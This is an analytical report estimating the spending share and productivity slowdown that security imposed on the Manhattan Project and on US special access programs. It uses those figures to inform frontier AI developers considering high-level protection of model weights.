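# What high-security programs spent on protection and how much it slowed them

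## How to measure what security costs

High-security programs are projects, plants and firms organized to guard against spies, saboteurs or thieves. Governments run many of them, such as secret weapons programs and nuclear laboratories. Others belong to defense contractors, power utilities and banks. All of them spend money on guards, locks, alarms, background checks and the staff to manage these. Protection also slows their work, because workers who wait for permissions and may not talk freely to colleagues get less done in a day.

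How much money and speed does a project give up to withstand a state-level attacker? Such an attacker is an intelligence service or military with a large budget, years of time and the ability to recruit insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

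Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever has them run the model. A state might steal the weights or instead try to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who quietly degrade a training run. Defense against such a state competes with AI development for money. The paper estimates that burying data centers deep underground to shield them from missiles would push a project's total spending to several hundred billion dollars and divert money from AI chips.

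Developers need good estimates of what security costs and how much it slows them, because those who underestimate may be overtaken by less careful rivals and those who overestimate may reject protection they could have managed. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to put Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, in place within six months of deciding to, without slowing innovation. Their target date for this option is 2028 or 2029, so for now the evidence on cost and delay has to come from older programs.

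### The vocabulary of classification

Much of that evidence comes from the US government and its contractors. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that a government classifies information by giving it a designation such as "Secret" and then restricting access to it. The main US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level. The holder must also need the information for their job.

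Compartmentalization applies the need-to-know rule strictly by giving each worker only what their task requires. This limits the harm that one spy or one stolen laptop can do. A special access program is a classified program with stricter rules than ordinary secret or top secret work. If the program is unacknowledged, its existence is also secret.

### Security share

The security share is spending on protection divided by a stated total, such as operating cost, revenue, IT budget or headcount. Stating the total matters because the same guards and locks can yield very different percentages depending on which one is used.

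A hypothetical firm spends $1 billion a year and employs 1,000 people, 80 of whom (8%) work in security. Staff account for 15% of the firm's costs, or $150 million, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and power. If security workers earn the average wage, they cost $12 million, or 1.2% of total costs. In surveys from the early 1990s, labor made up 60 to 80% of what US defense contractors billed as security. At that ratio, the firm's full security cost is $15 million to $20 million. That is 1.5 to 2% of its total costs, 1% or less of revenue if revenue is $2 billion, and 15 to 20% of an IT budget of $100 million.

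All of these percentages are correct. The gap between headcount and cost is widest in firms that spend mostly on machines, as AI developers do. The contractors' labor ratio may not suit AI developers either, if they rely largely on special hardware and buildings for protection.

The numerator, spending on security, is just as hard to pin down. GAO's *Classified Information* (1993), an audit for the US Congress, put the government's costs directly tied to classified information at a little over $350 million for 1992. That included $239 million for clearances, $58 million for secure equipment, $49 million for couriers and $6 million for declassification. The total excluded the billions of dollars a year spent on physical safeguards that protected classified and unclassified things together. The *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* (2005), from the Information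 Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, gives 1995 costs of $2.7 billion for the government alone and $5.6 billion with contractors. Its categories include physical security and computer security. The government figure for 1995 is nearly eight times the one for 1992, and most of the difference must come from what each report counted, since protection is unlikely to have grown that much in three years.

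ISOO warns that agencies would still make many of these expenditures if nothing were classified. Similarly, a data center would have a fence and a night guard even if no foreign state were interested in it. A developer deciding whether to defend against states should therefore look at the extra spending that the decision would cause, but most published figures are totals, which include spending that would happen anyway.

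### Direct, shared and hidden costs

*Redefining Security*, the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report to the US defense and intelligence chiefs, concluded that nobody had a good estimate of what security really cost, and compared that cost to an iceberg. The visible part includes direct costs, which a program records as security, such as locks, alarms, safes, vetting, and the wages of guards and security managers. It also includes shared overhead, which is harder to assign to a particular program. The pay of a guard who patrols a site with four programs, or of a corporate security manager who serves all of them, usually appears in a contractor's general expenses, so an analyst who looks only at one program's accounts will miss it.

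Hidden security costs are the time and opportunities lost to security rules, which no security budget records. The commission's chapter *Understanding Security Costs* describes a contractor that needed to move 170 employees onto a contract for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already held clearances, recorded in a database that the intelligence agencies shared. The agency still demanded new personal history statements and judged every case again, and after six months it had processed 32 people. The clerks' wages count as security spending, but the months the contract went without the other 138 workers do not.

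Industry surveys of the period tried and failed to estimate the hidden costs of security, including the hours employees spend on security questionnaires and escorting visitors. The commission could say only that these costs may be very large.

### Slowdown and useful output

Slowdown is the fraction by which security rules reduce the rate of useful work. If a team would finish ten experiments a week without the rules and finishes eight with them, its slowdown is 20%. Nobody can watch the same team work both ways at once, which is one reason measurements are scarce.

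How security slows research is better understood than how much it does so. Quist writes that researchers repeat work because they cannot learn that somebody has already done it, and that need-to-know rules stop scientists from discussing a problem fully with other groups. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives a similar list for AI companies. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They could not run some experiments, such as those that export large amounts of data from which an outsider might reconstruct the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to talk to and see fewer results from other teams. This is informed opinion rather than measurement. The experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),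 disagreed sharply about whether strict measures are worth the lost productivity, but those who favored the measures did not generally deny that the loss is large.

Share and slowdown combine in a simple way. Suppose a project has a fixed budget and spends a fraction *s* of it on security. A fraction 1 − *s* is left for the work. If the rules then cut what each remaining dollar achieves by a fraction *d*, the project produces, relative to the same project with no security,

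useful output = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*).

If a project spends 3% of its budget on security and security measures slow its work by 20%, its useful output is 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.776, or 77.6% of what it would otherwise be. The project loses 22.4% of its output, but only the 3% appears in its accounts. To make up the loss, it would need either a budget about 29% larger or about fifteen and a half months to do a year's work.

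| Security share | No slowdown | 20% slowdown | 40% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| 3% | 97.0% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% |

A one-point change in the share spent on security affects the result about as much as a one-point change in the slowdown. The slowdown dominates these examples because it is plausibly the larger number, and nobody records it. An error of two points in the share hardly changes the result, but an error of twenty points in the slowdown changes it a great deal.

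The formula simplifies by treating output as proportional to money and applying the slowdown to all of the work. An AI developer's training runs may continue at full speed while its researchers wait for approvals. A 20% slowdown of the researchers would then reduce output by less than 20%, or by more if everything depends on their next decision. To avoid double counting, time that engineers charge to a security account belongs in the share, and time they lose belongs in the slowdown. The two terms also affect each other. A project that hires more vetting staff and builds better tools might raise its share from 3% to 5% and cut its slowdown from 20% to 15%. Its output would then rise from 77.6% to about 80.8%, even though security would take up more of its budget.

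Spending on security and the slowdown it causes don't have to start at the same time. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post addressed to a company's chief information security officer, recommends that developers start early on the slow preparations for a network cut off from the outside world but leave out the last step, which hurts productivity. Its toy example is to lay extra network cables in the building and not use them yet. The think tank IFP likewise holds that building the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. On the numbers above, a developer that prepared this way would run at 97% of its potential output for years and drop to 77.6% only when the rules took effect.

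### Three traps in the figures

Security spending can buy secrecy or protection. Secrecy keeps an adversary from learning something, such as how a device works or that a project exists. Protection keeps an adversary from taking, damaging or stopping something, even if it is well known. A commercial nuclear plant is in plain view, and almost all its security spending goes to protection. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the opposite extreme, the orders that the US patent office used to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War. The orders required no guards or fences, and they seem to have worked, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war. But firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors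 were also less likely to cite patents that had long been secret, which Gross attributes to fewer follow-on inventions.

Secrecy mostly provides lead time over a rival. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to classification decisions, cites a 1977 estimate that the United States had spent about $10 million developing a warhead to strike hardened structures, and that an adversary who knew the successful approach could have done the same for about $2 million. An AI developer's research methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, are secrets of this kind. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the higher levels to interfere with work more when it protects insights than when it protects weights.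 Figures from a program that hid its own existence may therefore overstate the burden of guarding a well-known company's weights, and figures from a nuclear plant may understate the burden of keeping research ideas secret.

How much protection a dollar buys also depends on the attacker. *The Adversarial Discount (2026)*, a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, expresses this as a ratio *R*, the insecurity that one more unit of attack adds divided by the insecurity that one more unit of defense removes. When *R* is above 1, the attacker's investment is more effective. One component of *R* is an "erosion premium", |δ′(*a*)|*d*/δ(*a*), where *d* is the defender's investment so far (not the slowdown), *a* is the attacker's, and δ(*a*) is how effective defense remains against that attacker. The premium grows with *d* because an attacker who learns to defeat a type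 of defense devalues all of it that the defender has already bought. The model contains no budget data, but it gives a reason not to apply an old spending percentage to a new opponent.

Experts also disagree about what the strictest measures would achieve against states. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's earlier study of model weights, where opinions range from the view that the third of the five security levels would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The historical record doesn't resolve this disagreement, because a program that never caught a spy may have had none or missed one.

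Finally, the programs with surviving records may not be typical. ISOO's government total for 2005 leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which had classified its figure. The 1994 commission's staff reviewed defense budgets without the special access programs. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) notes that information of this kind had once been public but no longer was. The missing programs are probably those that spend the most on security, so the published averages are likely to be too low for a project that faces the same attackers. Historians also write about weapons that worked, and a project canceled after its security rules slowed it down leaves them few records.

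The figures for contractors could be too high or too low, because ISOO estimated them from companies that volunteered. In the surveys behind *Understanding Security Costs*, 10 to 20% of contractors with classified work accounted for 60 to 80% of all the security costs billed. An estimate from a sample with too few or too many of those firms will be far off.

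## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and handed it to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the start of 1947. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Later secret programs, including the US weapons laboratories, copied many of its security methods, and people who want a national AI project often use its name.

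The project's leaders expected Germany and Japan to spy on it, but the most serious espionage came from the Soviet Union, a wartime ally with a large diplomatic staff in the United States and insiders willing to help. The project therefore shows how an expensive security system fared against a state-level attacker.

### Fences, agents and compartments

Secrecy began before the Army became involved. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium fission, but most at first ignored them. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, reports that in April 1940 a scientific committee persuaded most researchers to withhold such papers. The same history reports that in June the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body, took over the uranium work and applied military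 rules to it, including clearances for all employees and strict compartmentalization.

The Army ran the project through a unit of its Corps of Engineers called the Manhattan District. Its three main sites were remote. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the light form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. Security was one of several reasons for choosing these sites. In its own history of Oak Ridge, the District listed terrain that would make security easier, as well as electric power, rail links and 370,000 gallons of water a minute. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the Clinch River protected the site on three sides, and armed guards patrolled a fence on the fourth.

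Los Alamos was a military post, and soldiers guarded it almost from the start. The Department of Energy's *Military Police* describes two lines of defense, one around the whole community and one around the Technical Area where the scientists worked. The inner fence was nine and a half feet high, with barbed wire, an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. The guards had no security clearances, so once the inner fence was finished, they could enter the Technical Area only to escort visitors who also lacked clearance. The Army also sent horses for mounted patrols, but the patrols proved impractical, and it gave up the last horses in January 1944.

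A counterintelligence detachment handled investigations. Tagg (2013), in *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*, counts 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents when it began and 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents by January 1945. They worked from Oak Ridge and eleven branch offices around the country. Their duties included background checks, guarding secret shipments and preventing fires. Some served as bodyguards for leading scientists, which also let the Army watch those scientists. Others worked undercover, including one who spent more than two years as a hotel clerk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

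Security staff also read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for mentions of the project. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary and imperfect. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far. The Army also censored mail at Los Alamos.

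Compartmentalization went furthest under the Army. District rules required managers to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The District divided the blueprints of its plants so that nobody who held one part could work out the whole. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and it told plant managers to spread their orders for raw materials over several firms. Workers at one of the Oak Ridge plants received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Congress also knew little about the project. Officials waited until early 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for a single fiscal year, to brief a few congressional leaders, who kept the information from most of their colleagues.

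### What the protection cost

Nobody appears to have published a total for the project's security spending. The most widely used breakdown of the project's costs covers spending through the end of 1945 and has no line for security. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reproduced that breakdown from an official history.

| Site or activity | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
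| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

These lines must include the cost of guards, fences and agents, unless the Army paid for some of them from other accounts. The number of security staff gives a rough idea of that cost.

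The military part of the security force is fairly well documented. The counterintelligence detachment had 309 members in January 1945, and the military police at Los Alamos peaked at 495, including officers. One company of military police arrived at each of the other two sites in July 1944, and a company usually had between 62 and 190 soldiers. The total is between 928 and 1,184 people.

Most of the guards at Oak Ridge and Hanford were probably civilians. Du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, had its own security patrol there. One of its leaders recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that the patrol was still hiring in November 1943, before the fences were complete. The number of civilian guards has to be assumed, so the estimate below uses 1% to 5% of the 125,000 people employed at the project's peak.

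| Group | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence detachment | 309 | 309 |
| Military police, Los Alamos | 495 | 495 |
| Military police, Oak Ridge and Hanford | 124 | 380 |
| Civilian guards (assumed) | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| Total | 2,178 | 7,434 |

The next step is to put a price on their time. The low case assumes $2,000 a year for each person, close to the average American wage of the period, and counts only the eighteen months from July 1944 to the end of 1945. The high case assumes $3,000 a year, to allow for food, housing and equipment, and three full years at peak strength. Labor then costs

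2,178 × $2,000 × 1.5 = $6.5 million in the low case, and

7,434 × $3,000 × 3 = $66.9 million in the high case.

Fences, alarms and safes added to the cost of labor. If labor was 60 to 80% of total security spending, as it was for American defense contractors half a century later, security cost between $8 million and $112 million, or about 0.4% to 6% of the project's $1.89 billion cost.

The high figure is deliberately generous, since employment peaked only briefly and much of the workforce was construction crews. It also depends heavily on the assumed number of civilian guards. In the high case, each additional 1% of the workforce employed as guards adds about one percentage point to the security share. The share could be well above 6% only if the guard force was much larger than the record suggests or security was defined more broadly.

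There is some case for the wider definition, which counts the town the Army built at Oak Ridge as security spending. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site* gives several reasons for building the town: the area had no spare housing, the roads to Knoxville were poor, and security officials wanted to keep workers away from the general population. The headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge, which seem to include the town, cost $156 million, or 8.3% of the project's total. Charging all of it to security would raise the upper estimate to about 14%. But most of the $156 million was the cost of putting a giant factory in the countryside, and the factory needed the electricity and water there anyway.

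The estimate entirely omits the costs of the FBI's investigations, the Office of Censorship and splitting orders between suppliers. The extra expense of split orders would look like an ordinary purchase in any account book.

Security's share of spending also differed greatly between the project's factories and its laboratory, which the project-wide average does not show. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) divides each site's costs into plant, which is probably construction and large purchases, and operations. Los Alamos spent $37 million on each. Its military police served there for about 32 months up to the end of 1945. They cost $1.9 million if they averaged 350 people at $2,000 a year each, or $4.0 million if they were at peak strength throughout and cost $3,000 a year each. On these assumptions, guards alone took 2.5 to 5.4% of all spending at Los Alamos, and 5 to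 11% of its operating costs. A laboratory with many secrets and little machinery will spend a high share on security even if it has no more guards than a factory.

### Szilard's eighteen months

The scientists complained about compartmentalization more than about any other security rule. At their universities they had discussed results with anyone interested. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had been among the first to call for secrecy in 1939, made the most specific accusation. After the war, he told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept the project from realizing it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the facts that would have shown this "were in a different compartment". "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said.

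If compartmentalization delayed the bomb by 18 months, as Szilard claimed, it cut the average rate of progress by 29%. The civilian research committee introduced the rules in June 1940, and the first bomb fell on a city 62 months later, in August 1945. By his estimate, the same work would have taken 44 months without the rules. Counting only from August 1942, when the Army's project began, would raise the slowdown to 50%.

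The later starting point does not fit Szilard's example, however. By 17 June 1942 President Roosevelt had approved the report that led to the building of the plants, so the project's leaders must by then have believed that large-scale production was possible. If the compartments blocked an insight, they did so earlier, when the program was small and civilian scientists were in charge. The example therefore provides little evidence about the stricter system the Army built afterwards.

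An earlier insight also probably would not have brought the bomb forward by the same amount. Work at Oak Ridge began in the fall of 1942. To finish eighteen months sooner at the same pace, it would have had to begin in the spring of 1941, and the government would have had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to an untested process before the United States was at war. Better communication between physicists might have made that more likely, but the project would also have needed money, construction labor and political support earlier, and Szilard did not explain how it would have gotten them.

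He did pick the right kind of example. Wellerstein notes that about 80% of the project's money went to plants for producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and that Germany fell far short of a bomb because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. A late start on the plants could delay the bomb by months, while a delay in some laboratory's calculations might not have delayed it at all if the laboratory would otherwise have finished early and waited for material.

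General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, called compartmentalization the heart of security and, unlike its critics, argued that it also raised efficiency by "making our people stick to their knitting". He said the project existed to make a weapon, and that scientists would have taken longer if they had followed their curiosity into other people's work. If he was right, compartmentalization did not slow the project and may have sped it up. But he gave no example of a group that worked faster because it knew less, and he was not a neutral judge of the rules because he had imposed them.

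Complaints from people closer to the management carry more weight than either man's general verdict. Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, worried in December 1942 that poor exchange of data was delaying solutions, and suggested exempting more senior people from the rules. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, thought in June 1943 that a proposed agreement on exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. It specified who could exchange information and how, and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors and the timetable for various developments. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, was soon dissatisfied with its links to the other sites. British officials who arrived in late 1942 thought compartmentalization already made efficient work impossible, although they also suspected the Americans of using the rules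 as an excuse to withhold information from them.

Most of these men were not hostile to security, and they wrote while the work was going on. Their testimony is strong evidence that the rules did some harm, but none of them estimated how long the delay was. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he still called the loss of talent and time a "stiff price".

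Some talented people left the project. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, quit Los Alamos after about a month because he thought he could do more for the war effort at Westinghouse. He compared working under the security policy to doing a very difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". Nobody can say how much his departure delayed the work.

### Why Los Alamos was more open

Condon complained even though Los Alamos was the least compartmentalized of the main sites. Scientists there with the right clearance could discuss almost any part of the bomb with one another, and they heard about the laboratory's progress at a weekly colloquium. Oppenheimer had insisted on this openness because the bomb's physics, explosives and metallurgy depended on one another. A change in one could make work on another useless, and a researcher who knew only a single part could not tell which problems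 mattered. He also had to persuade academic scientists to move to a remote mesa under Army control, and many would not have accepted the stricter rules at other sites.

Groves disliked the arrangement but accepted it. Two fences, armed guards, censored mail and many miles of empty country already isolated the laboratory. This isolation gave it some of the protection that other sites got from compartmentalization.

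Comparing Los Alamos with the other laboratories can't settle the dispute between Szilard and Groves, because the sites did different work under different directors, and Los Alamos began later and drew on what the others had found. If Los Alamos moved faster, openness is only one possible reason. The arrangement does show that Groves, though he believed strongly in compartmentalization, would relax it when he thought building the bomb required doing so.

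Groves also made exceptions to background checks. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway in July, calling him essential to the project. He later explained that every decision on security had to give way to finishing the bomb, because "speed of accomplishment was paramount". Because the project made exceptions for its most valuable people, security probably slowed it less than the same rules would have without exceptions.

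Security also interfered with ordinary labor relations. The Manhattan District's history of its personnel lists security restrictions, isolation, scarce housing and crowded transport among the things that made it harder to use workers well. Federal law gave workers a right to union elections, but the public hearings could have revealed secrets, so the government suspended most petitions. Oak Ridge opened to the unions only in 1946, and 19 other installations stayed closed. The record does not separate security's effect on output from the effects of bad housing and wartime labor shortages.

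The formula for useful output gives a wide range of results from these estimates. With a security share of 0.4% and no slowdown, the project would have achieved 99.6% of what it could have without security. With a share of 6% and Szilard's figure of 29% for the slowdown, it would have achieved 0.94 × 0.71, or about 67%. Most of the difference comes from the slowdown.

### Secret patents

Patents provide better evidence on one part of the hidden burden of secrecy. The project kept its own inventions secret on a large scale. In a comment on his article, Wellerstein reports that by the start of 1947 its patent officers had examined more than 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks and registered 5,600 inventions. They approved about 2,100 patent applications and had filed 1,250, equal to about 1.5% of all applications filed in the United States in 1946. This took time that scientists and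 patent lawyers could have spent on other work, and outside inventors could not learn from the results.

Gross's study of the wartime patent secrecy orders covers a much larger group of inventions than the dispute over the bomb does. Some firms received many orders and others few, so he could compare their later behavior, whereas no such comparison is available for the bomb. He found that the orders pushed heavily affected firms into other fields.

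The comparison is good evidence that secrecy can change what people choose to invent, but it is weaker evidence about a crash program. Firms in the study worried about patents they could not use or sell, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos had one assigned goal and full government funding. The study also does not show how many months a laboratory loses when its teams may not talk to each other.

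### Leaks, sabotage and spies

Groves commissioned an official history of the project in late 1944. It fills thirty-six volumes, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes the totals from the volume on intelligence and security. Agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. They also corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material.

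Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that mentioned the devastating energy in small amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and found it harmless. The 1,500 cases show how much work the rules created for the roughly 300 members of the detachment. They don't measure how well security worked, because the count depends on how hard the agents looked as well as how much people talked.

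The agents found no confirmed sabotage by an enemy. When the first great magnets at Oak Ridge failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. Somebody drove nails into vital power cables there, and investigators suspected disgruntled employees. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb struck a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford, but it had drifted across the Pacific and probably wasn't aimed at them. The guards may have helped prevent sabotage. But the project's leaders also found no sign of German spies, and if nobody tried to sabotage the project, the lack of sabotage doesn't show that the protection worked.

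Soviet spies succeeded in obtaining information from the project. In early 1943 counterintelligence agents learned that employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and the laboratory dismissed them. Information leaked from the laboratory again within about a year. In Chicago, a Soviet agent with engineering training had recruited several laboratory employees by early 1944. The FBI discovered him in April, after he had obtained considerable technical information.

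Nobody caught the spies at Los Alamos during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, learned much of the bomb's design there and gave it to the Soviets in June 1945 and later. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, also supplied information. The National Counterintelligence Center judges the spying at Los Alamos the most useful of all the Soviet wartime espionage against the project. Project agents learned of it only in the late summer of 1945. According to the official history, however, prompt action prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information.

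The greatest known loss thus came from the site with the most open discussion. Openness may have helped Fuchs, but he worked on the design itself and would have known a great deal about it under any rules that let him do his job. Stricter compartments might have reduced what he could hand over, but they could not have kept him from passing on his own work. Groves's fences and floodlights did not stop him either, because he had a pass.

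The Soviets stole a design for the American plutonium bomb, but they still had to build reactors and chemical plants before they could test a close copy in August 1949. Their spies had saved them research, which accounted for little of the American project's cost compared with building the plants. By contrast, someone who steals the weights of an AI model gets the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

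## Special access programs and the 1994 cost figures

After the Second World War the US government kept the Manhattan Project's approach for a small number of its most secret weapons. By the 1980s the Defense Department ran these as special access programs. Three of them developed stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. Lockheed's F-117 attack plane first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the government did not admit it existed until November 1988. Northrop's B-2 bomber first flew in 1989. The Defense Department canceled the A-12, a Navy attack plane designed by General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, in January 1991, before it had flown.

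In 1994 the Joint Security Commission published estimates of how much special access programs spent on security, with separate figures for programs the government acknowledged and programs it hid.

### Lists, cover and sealed rooms

*Classification Management*, a chapter of the Joint Security Commission's report, explains that officials created special access programs because they did not trust the ordinary system to enforce the need-to-know rule. That system had no way to limit which cleared people could see a particular secret. A special access program keeps a list of the people who have access, and its manager decides who is added. Nobody gets access through rank or title alone, according to Maroni's (1989) briefing for Congress, *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*.

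Managers often capped the number of people on a program's access list, which could slow simple work. The Joint Security Commission describes a government supervisor who needed more engineers than his list allowed. He admitted one engineer to the program, gave him a problem to think about and immediately removed him from the list, then did the same with the next. Several weeks later he readmitted them one by one to hear their answers. The cap did not reduce the number of people who learned the secret, but it kept them from discussing it together.

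Each manager could also write the program's security rules, so a contractor with several programs had to follow several sets of rules. At a March 1994 hearing, Jeffrey Smith, the chairman of the Joint Security Commission, described a building that was already inside a very secure area. The programs in it refused to share a secure room, so the company had to build six. He also said that one agency might require a 12-inch wall and another a 14-inch wall, and the contractor would have to pour two more inches of concrete (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Joint Security Commission*, 1995).

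Unacknowledged programs also need cover, a false or incomplete account of who is doing what. The Air Force unit that flew the F-117 also flew older A-7 jets, which gave it a public reason to exist. While the F-117 was secret, the unit flew it only at night. Contractors had to hide their links to the government. One contractor had 200 "sterile" telephones for this purpose, in addition to 318 secure lines for other classified work. The commission thought the military used cover too widely, sometimes to hide things that newspapers had already reported.

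The Defense Investigative Service normally inspected contractors that held secrets, but some special access contracts excluded it. According to Maroni, the service reviewed 101 programs at 607 contractor facilities in 1987 and found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected and another quarter had been inspected only once.

### Security as a share of operating cost

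The commission's chapter *Understanding Security Costs* gives direct security costs as shares of total operating cost. The table also shows what each share would come to in dollars for a program that spends $100 million a year.

| Type of program | Security share of operating cost | Cost on $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% | $0.5–1 million |
| Classified and acknowledged | 1–3% | $1–3 million |
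| Unacknowledged | 3–10% | $3–10 million |
| Highest estimate, from one manager | 40% | $40 million |

At the midpoints of these ranges, classified work adds 1.25 percentage points to the security share, and hiding the program's existence adds another 4.5. Most of the increase therefore comes with a kind of secrecy that a famous company could not use. However, hiding the program may not account for all of the 4.5 points, because unacknowledged programs may also have had better guards and stricter vetting than acknowledged ones.

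Contractors spent 60 to 80% of their billed security costs on labor, meaning security managers, guards, couriers and the clerks who tracked documents, and 10 to 30% on facilities and equipment. If a $100 million unacknowledged program spent $10 million on security, $6 million to $8 million would go to labor. The commission elsewhere assumed that a worker costs $250 a day, or about $65,000 a year. At that rate, the program would employ 92 to 123 security staff.

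The remaining billed costs, about 10%, were in contractors' general overhead. Adding them would raise a 10% security share to only about 11%, so shared overhead cannot explain much of the uncertainty. Buildings might matter more. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Dennis DeConcini said contractors had told him of buildings where security for secret programs cost twice as much as the building. The contractors then charged the expense to the government. Such costs fall mostly in a program's first years, so an average share of operating cost could easily understate them.

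The figures for unacknowledged programs are also the hardest to check. The commission called its ratios "verifiable data points" but did not say how many programs they came from or how it had chosen those programs. Its staff reviewed defense budgets that left out special access programs, and some intelligence agencies sent no usable data. Auditors validated the breakdown into labor and equipment, but it came from voluntary industry surveys, and contractors kept their accounts in very different ways. One government organization estimated that a system to track its own contractors' security costs would take $12 million to set up and $8 million a year to run.

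The 40% figure is even weaker. It comes from one unnamed manager of a special access program, who estimated that security costs "could be as high as" 40%. The commission cited the estimate in support of a widespread belief that these programs cost far too much to protect, but it provided no accounts and did not explain what the manager had counted.

A small program could still easily spend 40% of its budget on security. If a secure room, its guards and a security office cost $2 million a year however many people work there, they would take 40% of a $5 million budget, 10% of a $20 million budget and 2% of a $100 million budget. The manager's estimate may therefore be accurate for a tiny program but a poor guide to a large one. This also suggests that when six programs in one building each need their own room, the contractor's security share can rise without making anything much safer.

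GAO reported in 1997 that the Air Force expected the B-2 bomber to cost $44.75 billion to develop and buy. At 1 to 3% of that total, the range for acknowledged programs, security would have cost roughly $450 million to $1.3 billion, and at 10% it would have cost about $4.5 billion. These figures are only illustrations, because the commission's percentages apply to operating cost and nobody has published what the B-2 program spent on security.

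### Below the waterline

The commission compared security costs to an iceberg because it believed that the hidden part was much larger than the visible one. About nine-tenths of an iceberg is underwater. If the same share of security costs were hidden, an acknowledged program that spent 2% of its operating cost on security would lose another 18% to hidden costs. An unacknowledged program that spent 6.5% would lose another 58.5%, which is hard to believe of programs that built working aircraft on large budgets. The comparison is better evidence that managers thought the hidden costs were large than of how large they were.

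Of the 170 cleared employees who needed new approval from the Defense Intelligence Agency, 138 were still waiting after six months. Together they had missed 69 person-years of work on the contract. If the other 32 were approved at a steady rate, they waited three months on average and missed another 8 person-years. The team would then have worked 8 of the 85 person-years possible in those six months. At the same rate, the last employee would have started after about 32 months.

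The company may not have lost all of that work, because some of the 138 presumably stayed on other projects. If all of them sat idle, the delay would have cost about $4.5 million at $250 a day per person. The company would have lost very little if they all did equally useful work elsewhere, but the agency would still have waited for its order. The example shows a severe slowdown on one contract, but not how much the whole firm slowed down.

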